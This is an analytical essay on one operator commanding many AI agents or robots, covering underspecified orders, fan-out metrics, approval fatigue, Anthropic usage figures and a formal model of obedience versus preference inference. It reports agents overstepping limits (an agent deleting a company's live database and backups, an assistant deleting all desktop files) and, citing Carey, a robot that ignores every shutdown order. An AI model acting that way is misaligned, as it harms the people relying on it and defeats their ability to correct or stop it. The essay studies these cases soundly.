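# Obedience and preference inference when one operator commands many agents

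## One operator, many agents and short orders

One person can direct many machines at once if each machine works out some of its own steps. Drone operators and supervisors of warehouse robots do this, and so, increasingly, do programmers and office workers who run several AI systems at once. The *operator* is the person who gives the orders and is responsible for the result. An *agent* is a robot or AI system that carries out orders and chooses some of its own steps.

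An order to an agent seldom covers everything. This matters little when the operator has only one agent, which can simply ask, but an operator with dozens of agents is usually busy with another one. In the meantime, the agent can follow the order literally, act on its best guess about what the operator wants, queue a question, or do nothing. It is an open question in robotics and AI which of these is best, and whether agents should guess more freely when the operator is busy.

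### Why orders get short

An operator who spends a full hour directing 20 agents has three minutes for each. With 50 agents, the operator has 72 seconds to read what each one did and tell it what to do next. Fifty is a realistic number, given the software team at Amazon Web Services described in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026). The number of agents one person can direct effectively at once (the *fan-out*) also depends on how long each can work alone, so these times don't set a limit by themselves, but they are too short for the operator to watch everything. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the change as one from commanding to supervising. Close supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not with hundreds, so the operator has to choose which agents to look at.

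Some of the most detailed current figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describe its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees six to one. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to a news report on the same study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title is one employee's description of the job. Anthropic is an extreme case because it sells these agents and uses them unusually heavily, and the elapsed time presumably includes sessions that people left open while they were away. Still, the figures strongly suggest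 a shortage of human attention.

Even when an operator checks what an agent is doing, the check may be brief. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for adding a mode with fewer confirmations, though it may be that 93% of the requests deserve approval.

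An operator can also save time by giving shorter orders. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) say people leave things out because they lack either the time to spell everything out or knowledge of the domain. Adding agents makes the shortage of time worse and doesn't give the operator more domain knowledge. Orders don't have to get shorter, though. Doerrfeld reports that Kathy Kam, a director of engineering at Amazon Web Services, describes a shift toward planning and design decisions up front, and an operator who plans more can write more down before the agents start. But planning also takes attention, and no plan covers every case, so the agents still have to fill some gaps.

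Agents are meant, in large part, to fill gaps in their orders. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Few operators would want to reverse these roles. Problems start when an agent treats a choice as part of how to do the task but the operator sees it as part of what to do.

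### "Clear aisle 7"

Suppose one operator sends 20 warehouse robots the order "Clear aisle 7" and turns to something else. Under reading A, the robots should move the goods to overflow storage, perhaps because a crew is coming to repair the shelves. Under reading B, they should take the goods to the outbound dock, where a truck will collect them. The operator has one of these in mind. Each robot that follows the right reading gains 10 units, each that follows the wrong one loses 30, and waiting is worth 0.

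The group gains 200 units if all 20 robots get it right and loses 600 if they all get it wrong. If 15 get it right and 5 get it wrong, the gain of 150 cancels the loss of 150, and the operator is no better off than if every robot had stood still.

The numbers are invented, but they are deliberately lopsided. Goods shipped by mistake have to be brought back, and only after someone notices they are gone. A software agent's mistake can also do far more harm than its success would do good. Ji and colleagues recount the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent was reportedly working on a company's staging environment, the copy used for testing. The user meant the agent to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the system. No success on the staging copy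 would have been worth that. The zero for waiting makes caution look better than it is, because a real robot costs money while it stands idle and the aisle stays blocked.

### What the order leaves open

"Clear aisle 7" is an *underspecified order*, meaning that it fits several actions but the operator wants only some of them. The definition includes what the operator wants because every order omits something. For example, the operator also didn't say which pallet to lift first, but presumably doesn't care.

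Recent work on language-model agents (AI systems that take orders in ordinary language and act through software tools) has produced several definitions of an underspecified instruction, which mostly agree but classify the missing information differently. Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. In the example, the object is fairly clear, since the robots are to clear the goods in aisle 7. The operation is only partly stated, because the robots have to take the goods away but aren't told where. The scope is also unclear, because the cleaning cart at the far end may or may not be included.

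Huang and colleagues sort by goal, context and constraints instead, and within each they distinguish *ambiguous* information, which has several reasonable interpretations, from *missing* information. Under this scheme, "Clear aisle 7" has an ambiguous goal. If robots must keep out of the dock while a truck is reversing and the operator forgot to say so, the order is also missing a constraint. A robot could then interpret the goal correctly and still break the dock rule because it was never told about it.

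Whether an order is underspecified depends on its context as well as its wording. According to *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a request is underspecified when the request and the available context together fail to determine one intended sequence of actions. The same order to clear aisle 7 can therefore be clear enough on Monday, when the schedule shows a truck due to collect everything there, but underspecified on Tuesday, when the schedule is empty. The operator knows why the aisle needs clearing and may not notice that the robots have no record of the reason.

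### Obeying and inferring

*Literal obedience* means doing exactly what the order says. *Preference inference* means estimating what the operator wants from orders, context and past behaviour, and acting on the estimate. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) cites an early example of preference inference, the "Do What I Mean" systems of 1970, which tried to act on a user's intent instead of the literal order. The paper gives examples both for and against obeying orders. A coffee robot that ignores coffee orders will not sell well. A self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

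Their formal model leaves out the warehouse's main difficulty, because its orders are always complete. In the model, a human who knows what she wants orders the robot to take one particular action. The robot, which does not know what she wants, sees the order and chooses an action. Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it takes the action she ordered. The reason to depart from the order is that the human may have ordered the wrong thing, like the child in the car.

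An operator who orders "Clear aisle 7" may be right about what she wants, but the robot still can't simply do as she says, because her words don't pick out one action. Taking the goods to storage, taking them to the dock and dumping them in aisle 8 would all, strictly, satisfy the order. Literal obedience rules out little besides leaving the goods where they are. A robot that adds nothing to the order therefore has to ask or wait. If it moves the goods, it has either inferred something beyond her words or picked a destination blindly.

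This is why it can be hard to tell afterwards which policy failed. In an example from an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant may have taken the request too literally, or guessed very badly at what the user wanted. OpenAI classifies the case as misunderstanding the task, which fits both explanations.

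An agent may also fail to notice that an order is ambiguous. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents (systems that look things up and write long answers) into three classes when a request is vague. The agent asks a clarifying question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having recognised the gap. The third class is harder to spot in robots, because a robot that never noticed reading A drives to the dock exactly as one that compared A with B and chose B, and the operator sees the same dot moving across the map in both cases.

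OpenAI expects a good deal of inference from its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes agents filling in the details of underspecified instructions on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) says more broadly that models should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgment where instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Both texts describe OpenAI's aims, and in March the company wrote that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

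### Two ways to infer more aggressively

Suppose the warehouse operator is very busy and someone proposes that the robots should "infer more aggressively". That could mean two different things.

It could mean relying more on context to interpret the order. The robot checks the truck schedule, reviews earlier orders, and looks up what the operator did the last time an aisle needed clearing. Software agents have more and more of this context to use. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the October version of the Model Spec has a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools.

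Or it could mean that the robot acts on an interpretation at a lower level of confidence than before, while its estimate stays the same.

A robot whose reading has probability *p* of being right can expect 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) units from acting on it. This is more than the zero for waiting only if *p* is above 3/4, the same 15-out-of-20 split as before. If the words alone make reading A 60% likely, acting on A is worth −6 units on average, and the robot should wait. If it infers more aggressively by using more context, it checks the schedule, finds a truck due for exactly these goods, and ends up 90% confident in B. Acting on B is worth +6 units on average. If it infers more aggressively by requiring less confidence, it acts on A at 60% and sets off for overflow storage.

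An agent can use more context without lowering its confidence threshold for acting, or lower the threshold without using more context. It might read months of logs and still refuse to act below 95% confidence, or it might act on the three words alone. So whether agents should infer more aggressively for a busy operator may depend on which of the two is meant. Checking a schedule takes none of the operator's time, but an old habit in the logs can raise a robot's confidence without raising its chance of being right, in which case its 90% confidence is too high. Lowering the threshold doesn't improve an agent's guess. It can help only if waiting is worse than the zero in the example, which may well be true with a busy operator.

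Using 20 robots instead of one also means that their mistakes may be connected. In a *shared misreading*, many agents misinterpret an order in the same way for the same reason, as when all 20 robots consult the same outdated schedule and drive to the dock. In *error propagation*, one agent's mistake spreads to others through messages, shared work or physical blockage, as when one robot wrongly records a rack as empty and the rest use that record to plan their routes.

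### Menus, forms and sentences

How much an agent has to infer depends partly on the form of its orders. An operator of a drone swarm may pick a tactic from a list, such as searching a block or surrounding a building, and let the software decide which drone flies where. An item on a list has a fixed meaning, although the list may not contain what the operator wants. A warehouse robot usually receives an order as a structured task, with fields for the item, its pickup location and its destination. Language-model agents take free text, which can include phrases like "the old one" or "the stale config". Ji and colleagues put these phrases into their test instructions because several objects could match them.

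By this measure, "Clear aisle 7" is a free-text order, even though its setting is a warehouse. A system with a required destination field would not accept it until the operator had chosen between storage and dock, so the robots would never have to infer the destination. The example fits best where a language model turns the operator's sentences into tasks for the robots. The model then fills in the destination once, and all 20 robots drive there.

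## How many agents one person can direct

An operator who gives each of 20 agents three minutes an hour leaves each one alone for the other 57. Some agents can work that whole time, while others get stuck after nine minutes and do nothing for the remaining 48. In the early 2000s, roboticists began to measure this difference with two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to give one agent its next order.

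### The basic formula

Suppose each agent has a neglect time of 9 minutes and an interaction time of 3. When the operator finishes with one agent, she has 9 minutes before it needs her again. That is enough for three other agents at 3 minutes each, after which she returns to the first. She can keep four agents going. In general, she can serve NT/IT other agents while the first one works, so the fan-out (FO) is

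FO = NT/IT + 1 = (NT + IT)/IT

This is the formula from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), except that they used "interaction effort" instead of interaction time. Much of the interaction happens in the operator's head, and they doubted that anyone could time it directly. They called the inverse, IT/(NT + IT), robot attention demand. Each agent in the example takes a quarter of the operator's attention, so four agents take all of it.

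If the same operator takes on 20 agents, a full round takes 60 minutes. In that hour each agent works alone for 9 minutes, gets attention for 3 and waits for 48. On average, three agents are working alone at any moment, one is with the operator and 16 are waiting. With four agents, three were also working alone and one was with the operator, so the extra 16 add nothing to the amount of work done.

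Neglect time depends partly on what the operator counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's effectiveness as falling with the time since anyone last paid attention to it. Neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below some minimum. The same robot has a shorter neglect time if the operator sets a higher minimum or sends it into a more cluttered building.

Neglect time can also rise without any benefit. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it doesn't search the building any faster. Giving the robot a very detailed order might not help either. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders written in formal logic and then reasons on its own for a long time, but writing the logic might take so much effort that the operator ends up worse off. In the example, an order that takes 6 minutes to write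 instead of 3 must keep the agent going for more than 18 minutes to raise the fan-out above four.

### How Olsen and Wood measured it

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tried to measure these quantities with simulated robots searching a maze. They first estimated neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the ones people allowed in practice. Videotapes showed that this was because users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and many didn't trust the robots with distant goals, so they gave them nearer ones.

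Olsen and Wood therefore switched to *activity time* (AT), which runs from the moment a user gives a robot a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Their version of the formula is

FO = AT/IT, where AT = O × IT + NT

O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also moving. It is about 1 for a car, which moves while the driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot that stands still during setup. This formula gives the same four agents as before when O = 1, but only three when O = 0, because the agent receiving its order no longer counts as active. Many software agents are probably closer to O = 0, since they do nothing while the operator types.

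To measure fan-out, the researchers gave each person 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and counted at regular intervals how many were active. Adding robots one at a time until performance stopped improving would have taken many more runs. The researchers could not observe interaction time, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out and called the result "interaction effort", a more cautious term.

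They built three types of robot. The simple one drove straight at its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. Another bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer. The third planned a route around whatever lay within its sensor range. All three had the same controls, so if the formula was right, interaction effort should have come out the same for all three. Paid students tested individually didn't try very hard, so Olsen and Wood put eight people in a room and had them race for cash prizes. These are the averages from the first two races, which differed only in how much of the maze was blocked:

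| Robot | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varies by a factor of six, but interaction effort stays near 3. The differences in interaction effort between robot types were not statistically significant in either race. Olsen and Wood took this as support for their formula.

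I would be a weaker test than it looks, though, if one asks what AT/FO actually measures.

Each command starts one period of activity, so the average number of active robots (the fan-out) equals the rate of commands multiplied by the average length of an activity. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average time between commands. The values near 3 in the column mean that people gave a command about every three time units, whichever robots they had. They don't show that each robot needed three units of attention, because someone with 18 robots always has another one to click on.

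Still, the gap was mostly similar across types of robot, which wasn't guaranteed. People gave orders at a fairly steady rate, and fan-out depended on how long each order kept a robot usefully busy.

The steady rate did not hold in some later races. On a smaller display, where users had to scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by about a quarter for the two smarter robots and by 46% for the simple one. Fan-out for the simple robot fell to 1.12, so its users were in effect driving one robot, and they spent their time entering commands instead of planning. The simulation was also easier than real conditions, because its robots never crashed or fell into holes. Olsen and Wood expected users in the real world to trust their robots less and so leave them alone for shorter periods.

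The task can also limit how many agents one person can direct. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, they got in each other's way, and the measured fan-out was low even though the users could have handled more robots. Twenty robots in aisle 7 might also block each other.

### Agents that wait

In the 20-agent example, the 48 minutes of waiting cost nothing in the formula. For a drone that is burning fuel or about to miss its target, that can't be right. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added *wait time* (WT), which is how long an agent that needs the operator stands idle or works badly before it gets attention:

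FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a neglect time of 9, an interaction time of 3 and an average wait of 3, the fan-out drops from 4 to 2.5.

Cummings and Mitchell distinguished three reasons a drone may have to wait: the operator is working out what its situation is, it is in a queue behind other drones, or the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. They count the third as a loss of *situation awareness*, meaning an up-to-date picture of what is going on. In their simulation, including wait times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could direct by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

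This last result matters to anyone who hopes to solve the problem with more automation. An operator who rarely has to intervene has fewer queues to deal with, but she also has less reason to keep looking and may take longer to notice the one drone in trouble.

The formula counts an agent's waiting time as the operator's time, although she spends it helping another agent. For the 20 agents that wait 48 minutes each, it gives a fan-out of about 1.2, even though three or four of them are active at any moment. The formula makes more sense as a penalty for keeping agents waiting than as a count of active agents, and the penalty's size should depend on how much harm the waiting does.

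### Why four agents may really be three

The basic formula assumes that agents need attention one at a time, each just as the operator becomes free. Suppose instead that the four agents in the example work for an average of 9 minutes and then need an average of 3 minutes of attention, with both times varying at random. In the standard queueing model with one operator and exponentially distributed times, about 3.2 agents are working or getting attention at any moment, instead of 4. Each agent waits about 3 minutes per round. The operator still has nothing to do 21% of the time, because three agents may need her at once, leaving other times when none does.

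She could take on spare agents to fill the gaps. With six agents, she is busy 95% of the time and about 3.8 of them are active, but each agent now waits about 7 minutes per round. That may be worthwhile for inexpensive software processes but not for forklifts.

Switching between agents also takes time. Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, deciding what it should do next, and entering the command. Choosing and recalling take more work as the number of robots grows. In one of their races, they varied the speed of the bounce robots. With the slowest robots, people had 4.44 active and interaction effort was 3.51. With the fastest, they had 1.62 active and interaction effort was 2.53. Effort was higher when more robots were active, as expected, though speed itself may explain some of the difference. If switching adds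 one minute to each interaction in the running example, the fan-out falls from 4 to 3.25.

Olsen and Goodrich thought that, of the four parts, recovering the context would probably limit fan-out the most, however capable the robots became. Better software can help the operator choose which robot to attend to. It could show her each robot in turn, which takes no effort but may leave an urgent case until last, or it could show her the robot that seems to need her most. But if the software measures need by lack of progress, it will keep showing her a robot with a broken wheel when the best thing to do is abandon it. She also may not know why the software chose a particular robot, which makes the context harder to recover.

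These demands may be part of why OpenAI says one person can comfortably manage only three to five coding agent sessions at once.

An operator can direct more agents by giving orders to groups instead of individuals. In a field exercise, one person supervised about 100 robots this way. "Clear aisle 7" is also a group order. If it takes 3 minutes to give and goes to 20 robots, it takes 9 seconds per robot, and the basic formula gives a fan-out of 61. But the robots will probably run into different problems afterwards, and the operator may have to deal with those one at a time.

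### Anthropic's figures

The robot experiments are old, and most used simulations. Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own staff covers people who direct agents all day at work. Wilmers and colleagues combined personnel records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack messages and interview scorecards, and spoke to 17 employees, according to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. They found six agent hours for every employee hour, which resembles a fan-out of six. In the research organisations, the ratio was 19 to one.

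Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), lists definitions that make the comparison harder. Agent hours cover only interactive sessions that employees started themselves, including time agents spend using tools but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. They also include the hours of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task and which the employee may never deal with. Employee hours are the headcount multiplied by 40 hours a week.

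Six to one therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week. If all of them fell within the 40 working hours, each employee would have an average of six agents active at once. If they were spread evenly over the whole week, day and night, the average would be 1.4. The real number is presumably in between, and some of those agents will be subagents. Six is probably too high for the average fan-out, though heavy users may well exceed it.

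Agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. This happens to match the worked example, where 20 agents wait 48 minutes out of 60, but it is weak evidence about fan-out because it shows only that one open session in five was active on average. Someone who opens 20 sessions and can keep four going would produce the same figure as someone who opens five and can keep only one going.

Sessions left open at night and during lunch can also inflate the figure. Suppose an agent works for four hours of an eight-hour day and waits for the other four. If its user leaves the session open until the next morning, the agent has been idle for 20 hours out of 24, or 83% of the time, though it waited for only half the working day. If the 80% figure leaves out long waits, as the count of agent hours does, most nights are excluded and the agents do wait about four minutes for every minute they work.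 If it counts all elapsed time, much of the 80% could be time when users were asleep.

Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude agents built 11 features for his phone app. Another agent managed them, approved their plans and merged their work. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours, and the rest went on tasks such as builds, tests and checks in a phone simulator. More human attention would not have made the tests run faster. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. This was one person's app on one night, and his 26% is not comparable with Anthropic's 20% because Anthropic would count much of that tool time as work.

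A lot of waiting by agents may not be a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. A session left open overnight costs very little compared with an engineer's time, so it makes sense to let the agent wait unless other work depends on the result.

The problem with nights and breaks doesn't affect the figures on reading. Wilmers and colleagues took the amount of text that agents produced in interactive sessions and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department. Reading a week of output would take an employee in marketing and communications 12 hours, one in legal and policy 26, and one in finance and accounting 43. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. That is about 6.4 million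 words per person per week, and someone who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through 9% of them.

Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, since much of it is probably intermediate steps, and a test can often check code faster than a person can. But reading code closely enough to find a mistake is much slower than 250 words a minute. Whatever the right number is, engineers at Anthropic can't be reviewing most of what their agents write, so they are neglecting those agents in the technical sense even when they are at their desks.

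There is some evidence that code quality hasn't declined. Dominguez reports that people deleted or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. This is reassuring about ordinary defects, but the comparison wouldn't necessarily reveal that an agent had built the wrong thing well if nobody noticed.

Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents. The study calls this *meta-work*, which includes writing instructions for agents, planning runs with several agents, setting agents to review each other and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. An automatic classifier estimated these shares from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring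 Draws Doubt* (2026), which retells a Guardian article, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, which the classifier didn't measure.

Meta-work doesn't fit neatly into the fan-out formula because an hour spent on a dashboard is interaction time that belongs to no particular agent. That hour is worthwhile if it shortens many later interactions or lets agents run for longer, but the study's figures don't show how often this happens.

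Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. Park notes that Anthropic published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. The finding that people can't keep up with the agents' speed also flatters the company's own product. The direction of the findings is believable because it fits the robot studies, but the exact numbers deserve less trust.

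### Approval fatigue

Many agents stop to ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request ends the agent's neglect time early. If permission requests cut the neglect time in the example from 9 minutes to 3, and each interaction still takes 3 minutes, the fan-out is two.

An operator who directs more agents has less time for each request. Twenty agents that each make ten requests an hour produce 200 requests, which leaves her 18 seconds for each if she does nothing else. She can keep up only by looking less closely. After a long run of harmless requests, she may start to approve them out of habit (*approval fatigue*) and approve a rare harmful one too.

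An operator who skims would score better on the fan-out formula, because it doesn't measure whether her decisions are good. If skimming cuts her interaction time from 3 minutes to 1, her fan-out rises from 4 to 10. It would be higher still if she approved everything without reading it.

The evidence that frequent permission requests tire people into missing harmful ones is suggestive but thin. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that IBM researchers who interviewed developers named the stream of permission requests as one cause of "vibing fatigue", along with the cost of switching between tasks. Interviews can show that people feel worn out, but not that they miss harmful requests. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code doesn't show that either. A more informative test would plant some requests that ought to be refused and count how many the operator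 approves, at the start of a shift and again after several hours.

Agents make things worse when they present every request in the same way. An engineer in Anthropic's study compared them to children who sound equally upset whether they need a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Hochstein connects this to an older idea in research on automation, that a machine has to keep track of what people are doing and intending before it can be a good team member. An agent without that knowledge can't judge whether its question is worth an interruption. The operator then has to open each request to find out how urgent it is, and by then most of the disruption from switching tasks has already happened.

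Agents can reduce the load by asking for permission less often. Fortin suggests that operators count how often an agent stops for them in a day and note whether they ever answer anything other than yes. They can then allow routine actions in advance and have agents stop only for actions like payments and deletions. Fortin's company, Kin, sells a tool for this. When an application sends more than ten requests in a minute, the tool groups the rest so the user can answer them all at once. This saves a lot of clicking, but a harmful request may be even easier to miss in a group of thirty than on its own.

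### What it takes to direct 20

To raise her fan-out from 4 to 20, the operator in the example could keep the neglect time at 9 minutes and cut each interaction to 28 seconds. It's hard to see how she could remember what an agent was doing, decide what it should do next and tell it in that time without the kind of skimming that leads to approval fatigue. Or she could keep the 3-minute interactions and use agents that work alone for 57 minutes, or 147 minutes if she wanted to direct 50 of them.

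Some of the extra time can come from competence. The planning robots in Olsen and Wood's maze ran for longer because they could find their way around obstacles, and the user's intended destination was always clear. But an agent given a short order in ordinary language will often stop because it has reached a choice the order doesn't settle. To keep working, it has to make that choice itself.

An agent that reaches such a choice every 9 minutes will make six of them alone in 57 minutes. If each choice independently has a 90% chance of being what the operator would have wanted, the agent gets all six right only 53% of the time. At 99%, it does so 94% of the time. A small difference in how well an agent interprets orders can therefore determine whether it can be left alone for an hour.

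Measured fan-out may not show whether robots are doing what their operator wants. Olsen and Wood could count every moving robot in the maze as effective because a moving robot was always getting closer to the goal its user had set. In the warehouse, the same measure would count 20 robots as effective even if they were carrying the contents of aisle 7 to the wrong place.

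## When an agent should obey and when it should infer

An agent that works alone for an hour has to fill gaps in its orders, and some of those orders will be wrong. For example, an operator with 20 robots will sometimes type "dock" when she means "storage". The 2017 model by Milli and colleagues allows for wrong orders and quantifies what a robot gains by departing from them.

### Obedience and autonomy advantage

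Each round of the model consists of one order and one action by the robot. Every action has *features*, numbers that describe it, such as how far the goods travel or how long the aisle stays blocked. The reward for action *a* in situation *s* is

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights the human gives them. Only the human knows θ, but she and the robot both want the reward to be as high as possible.

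The human is *noisily rational*, which means she orders an action with probability proportional to exp(R/β). If β is close to 0, she nearly always orders the best action, and if β is very large, she orders at random. In between, she often mixes up actions that are almost equally good but rarely orders a terrible one.

An obedient robot carries out whatever she orders. An inferring robot estimates θ from all her orders so far, including the latest, and takes the best action under that estimate. Milli and colleagues compare robots by their obedience O and their *autonomy advantage* Δ:

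O = P(robot's action = ordered action)

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the average extra reward a robot earns compared with following orders. A fully obedient robot (O = 1) has Δ = 0, so a robot can gain from autonomy only if it sometimes disobeys.

### Why inference pays when the model is right

Suppose the operator always wants goods from a cleared aisle to go to the same place, either storage or the dock, but she names the wrong one in 10% of her orders. As before, a delivery to the right place gains 10 units and a delivery to the wrong one loses 30. An obedient robot gains 6 units per order on average. A robot that knew where she wanted the goods would gain 10, so autonomy could add at most 4 units per order.

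A robot that infers its operator's preference starts at even odds between storage and the dock. After one order for storage, it is 90% sure that the operator prefers storage, and it complies. After three such orders, the odds are 729 to 1 in favor of storage. If the next order is for the dock, the odds fall only to 81 to 1, so the robot still takes the goods to storage.

The robot treats the latest order as evidence and overrides it only when everything it has learned, including that order, favours another action. If its model of the operator is correct, it gains from these overrides on average. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the average of all possible preferences, weighted by probability, and that its autonomy advantage, meaning its expected gain over an obedient robot, is not negative in any round. An obedient robot does equally well only if the human never errs.

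The table shows what happens in the example if the operator errs more often. The last column is the average number of orders before the robot is 99% sure of one destination.

| Wrong orders | Reward per order from obeying | Most the robot can gain by inferring | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4 | about 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | about 7 |
| 30% | −2 | 12 | about 15 |

When an operator makes more mistakes, a robot can gain more by inferring the operator's preferences instead of obeying, because an obedient robot carries out those mistakes. But each order is also weaker evidence of what the operator wants, so the robot takes longer to achieve that gain. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation.

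The full calculation takes a lot of computation in complex tasks, so they also study a robot that uses *maximum likelihood*. It picks the weights under which the human's orders would have been most probable, and ignores how plausible those weights were beforehand. This makes it more obedient at the start. Suppose a robot is 95% sure of storage before it gets any orders, and the first order, from an operator who errs 10% of the time, is for the dock. The full calculation still gives storage a probability of 68%, so a robot using it would disobey. The maximum-likelihood robot goes to the dock, because a preference for the dock explains the order best. In general, the maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some other inferring robot would follow. It rejects a first order only if no set of weights could make that action the best one.

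The maximum-likelihood robot also doesn't need an estimate of how often the human errs. In the storage example, it goes with the majority of her orders whether she errs 10% or 30% of the time. The full calculation depends on the error rate and can give wrong results if designers misjudge it.

### Simulations and missing features

The simulations used 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, with random weights and feature values. The maximum-likelihood robot earned more than an obedient one, and its advantage rose toward the maximum while its obedience fell. Eventually it followed orders only when they were optimal.

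These settings favour inference. By a rough calculation, a human with β = 2 orders the best of the ten actions only about half the time, so an agent can gain a lot by overruling her. Few warehouse operators are likely to make mistakes that often.

In these runs, the robot also knew which features mattered. Milli and colleagues then removed features from its model or added irrelevant ones. With extra features, the robot still gained from autonomy and was more obedient than with the correct model, presumably because it had more ways to make sense of an order. With missing features, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning its owner would have been better off with a robot that just did as she said.

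Suppose the operator wants goods taken to storage unless a truck is waiting, and the robot's model has no feature for trucks. After a week of orders for storage, a truck arrives and she orders the goods to the dock. The robot can't represent her reason, so it treats the order as a mistake and takes the goods to storage. Its confidence in overruling her grows with the number of her past orders it has seen.

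Milli and colleagues propose a trial period that catches some of these faults. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it also works out what a maximum-likelihood robot would have done if that had been its first order. With the right features, that choice should almost always match the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. In simulation, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

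The check depends on finding orders that no preference could explain, which is harder with two actions than with ten. In the truck example, it would find none and the robot would pass, because an order for storage or the dock could come from someone who prefers that location. To spot the problem, the check would have to compare orders from days with and without trucks.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes another way a robot with a broken model can pass the check. If the robot's software treats two different actions as one, the robot can seem to predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial and then always carry out the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

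### From one robot to twenty

In the model, nothing the robot does in one round affects the next, whereas in a warehouse, goods shipped on Monday are still gone on Tuesday. The robot also can't ask for clarification. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) trained simulated robots to decide which commands were too risky to carry out. When they removed the options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative, the share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5%, and a score for how well the robots refused the right commands fell from 0.81 to 0.46. A model that allows only obeying and overriding may therefore make both look worse than they need to be.

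The model also has only one robot, so the proofs by Milli and colleagues don't cover one operator commanding many agents, but the storage example gives a rough idea of what would change.

Suppose the operator gives one order every three minutes. If she has 20 robots, each gets one order an hour instead of 20. Suppose also that dividing her attention raises her error rate from 10% to 20%. A robot that learns only from its own orders then needs about seven hours to become 99% sure of what she wants, compared with about 12 minutes if it had her full attention.

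The robots can avoid most of this delay if each one learns from the orders given to all of them. The whole group is then 99% sure after about 20 minutes. This assumes that the operator wants the same thing from every robot, which may be false if some of them handle frozen food.

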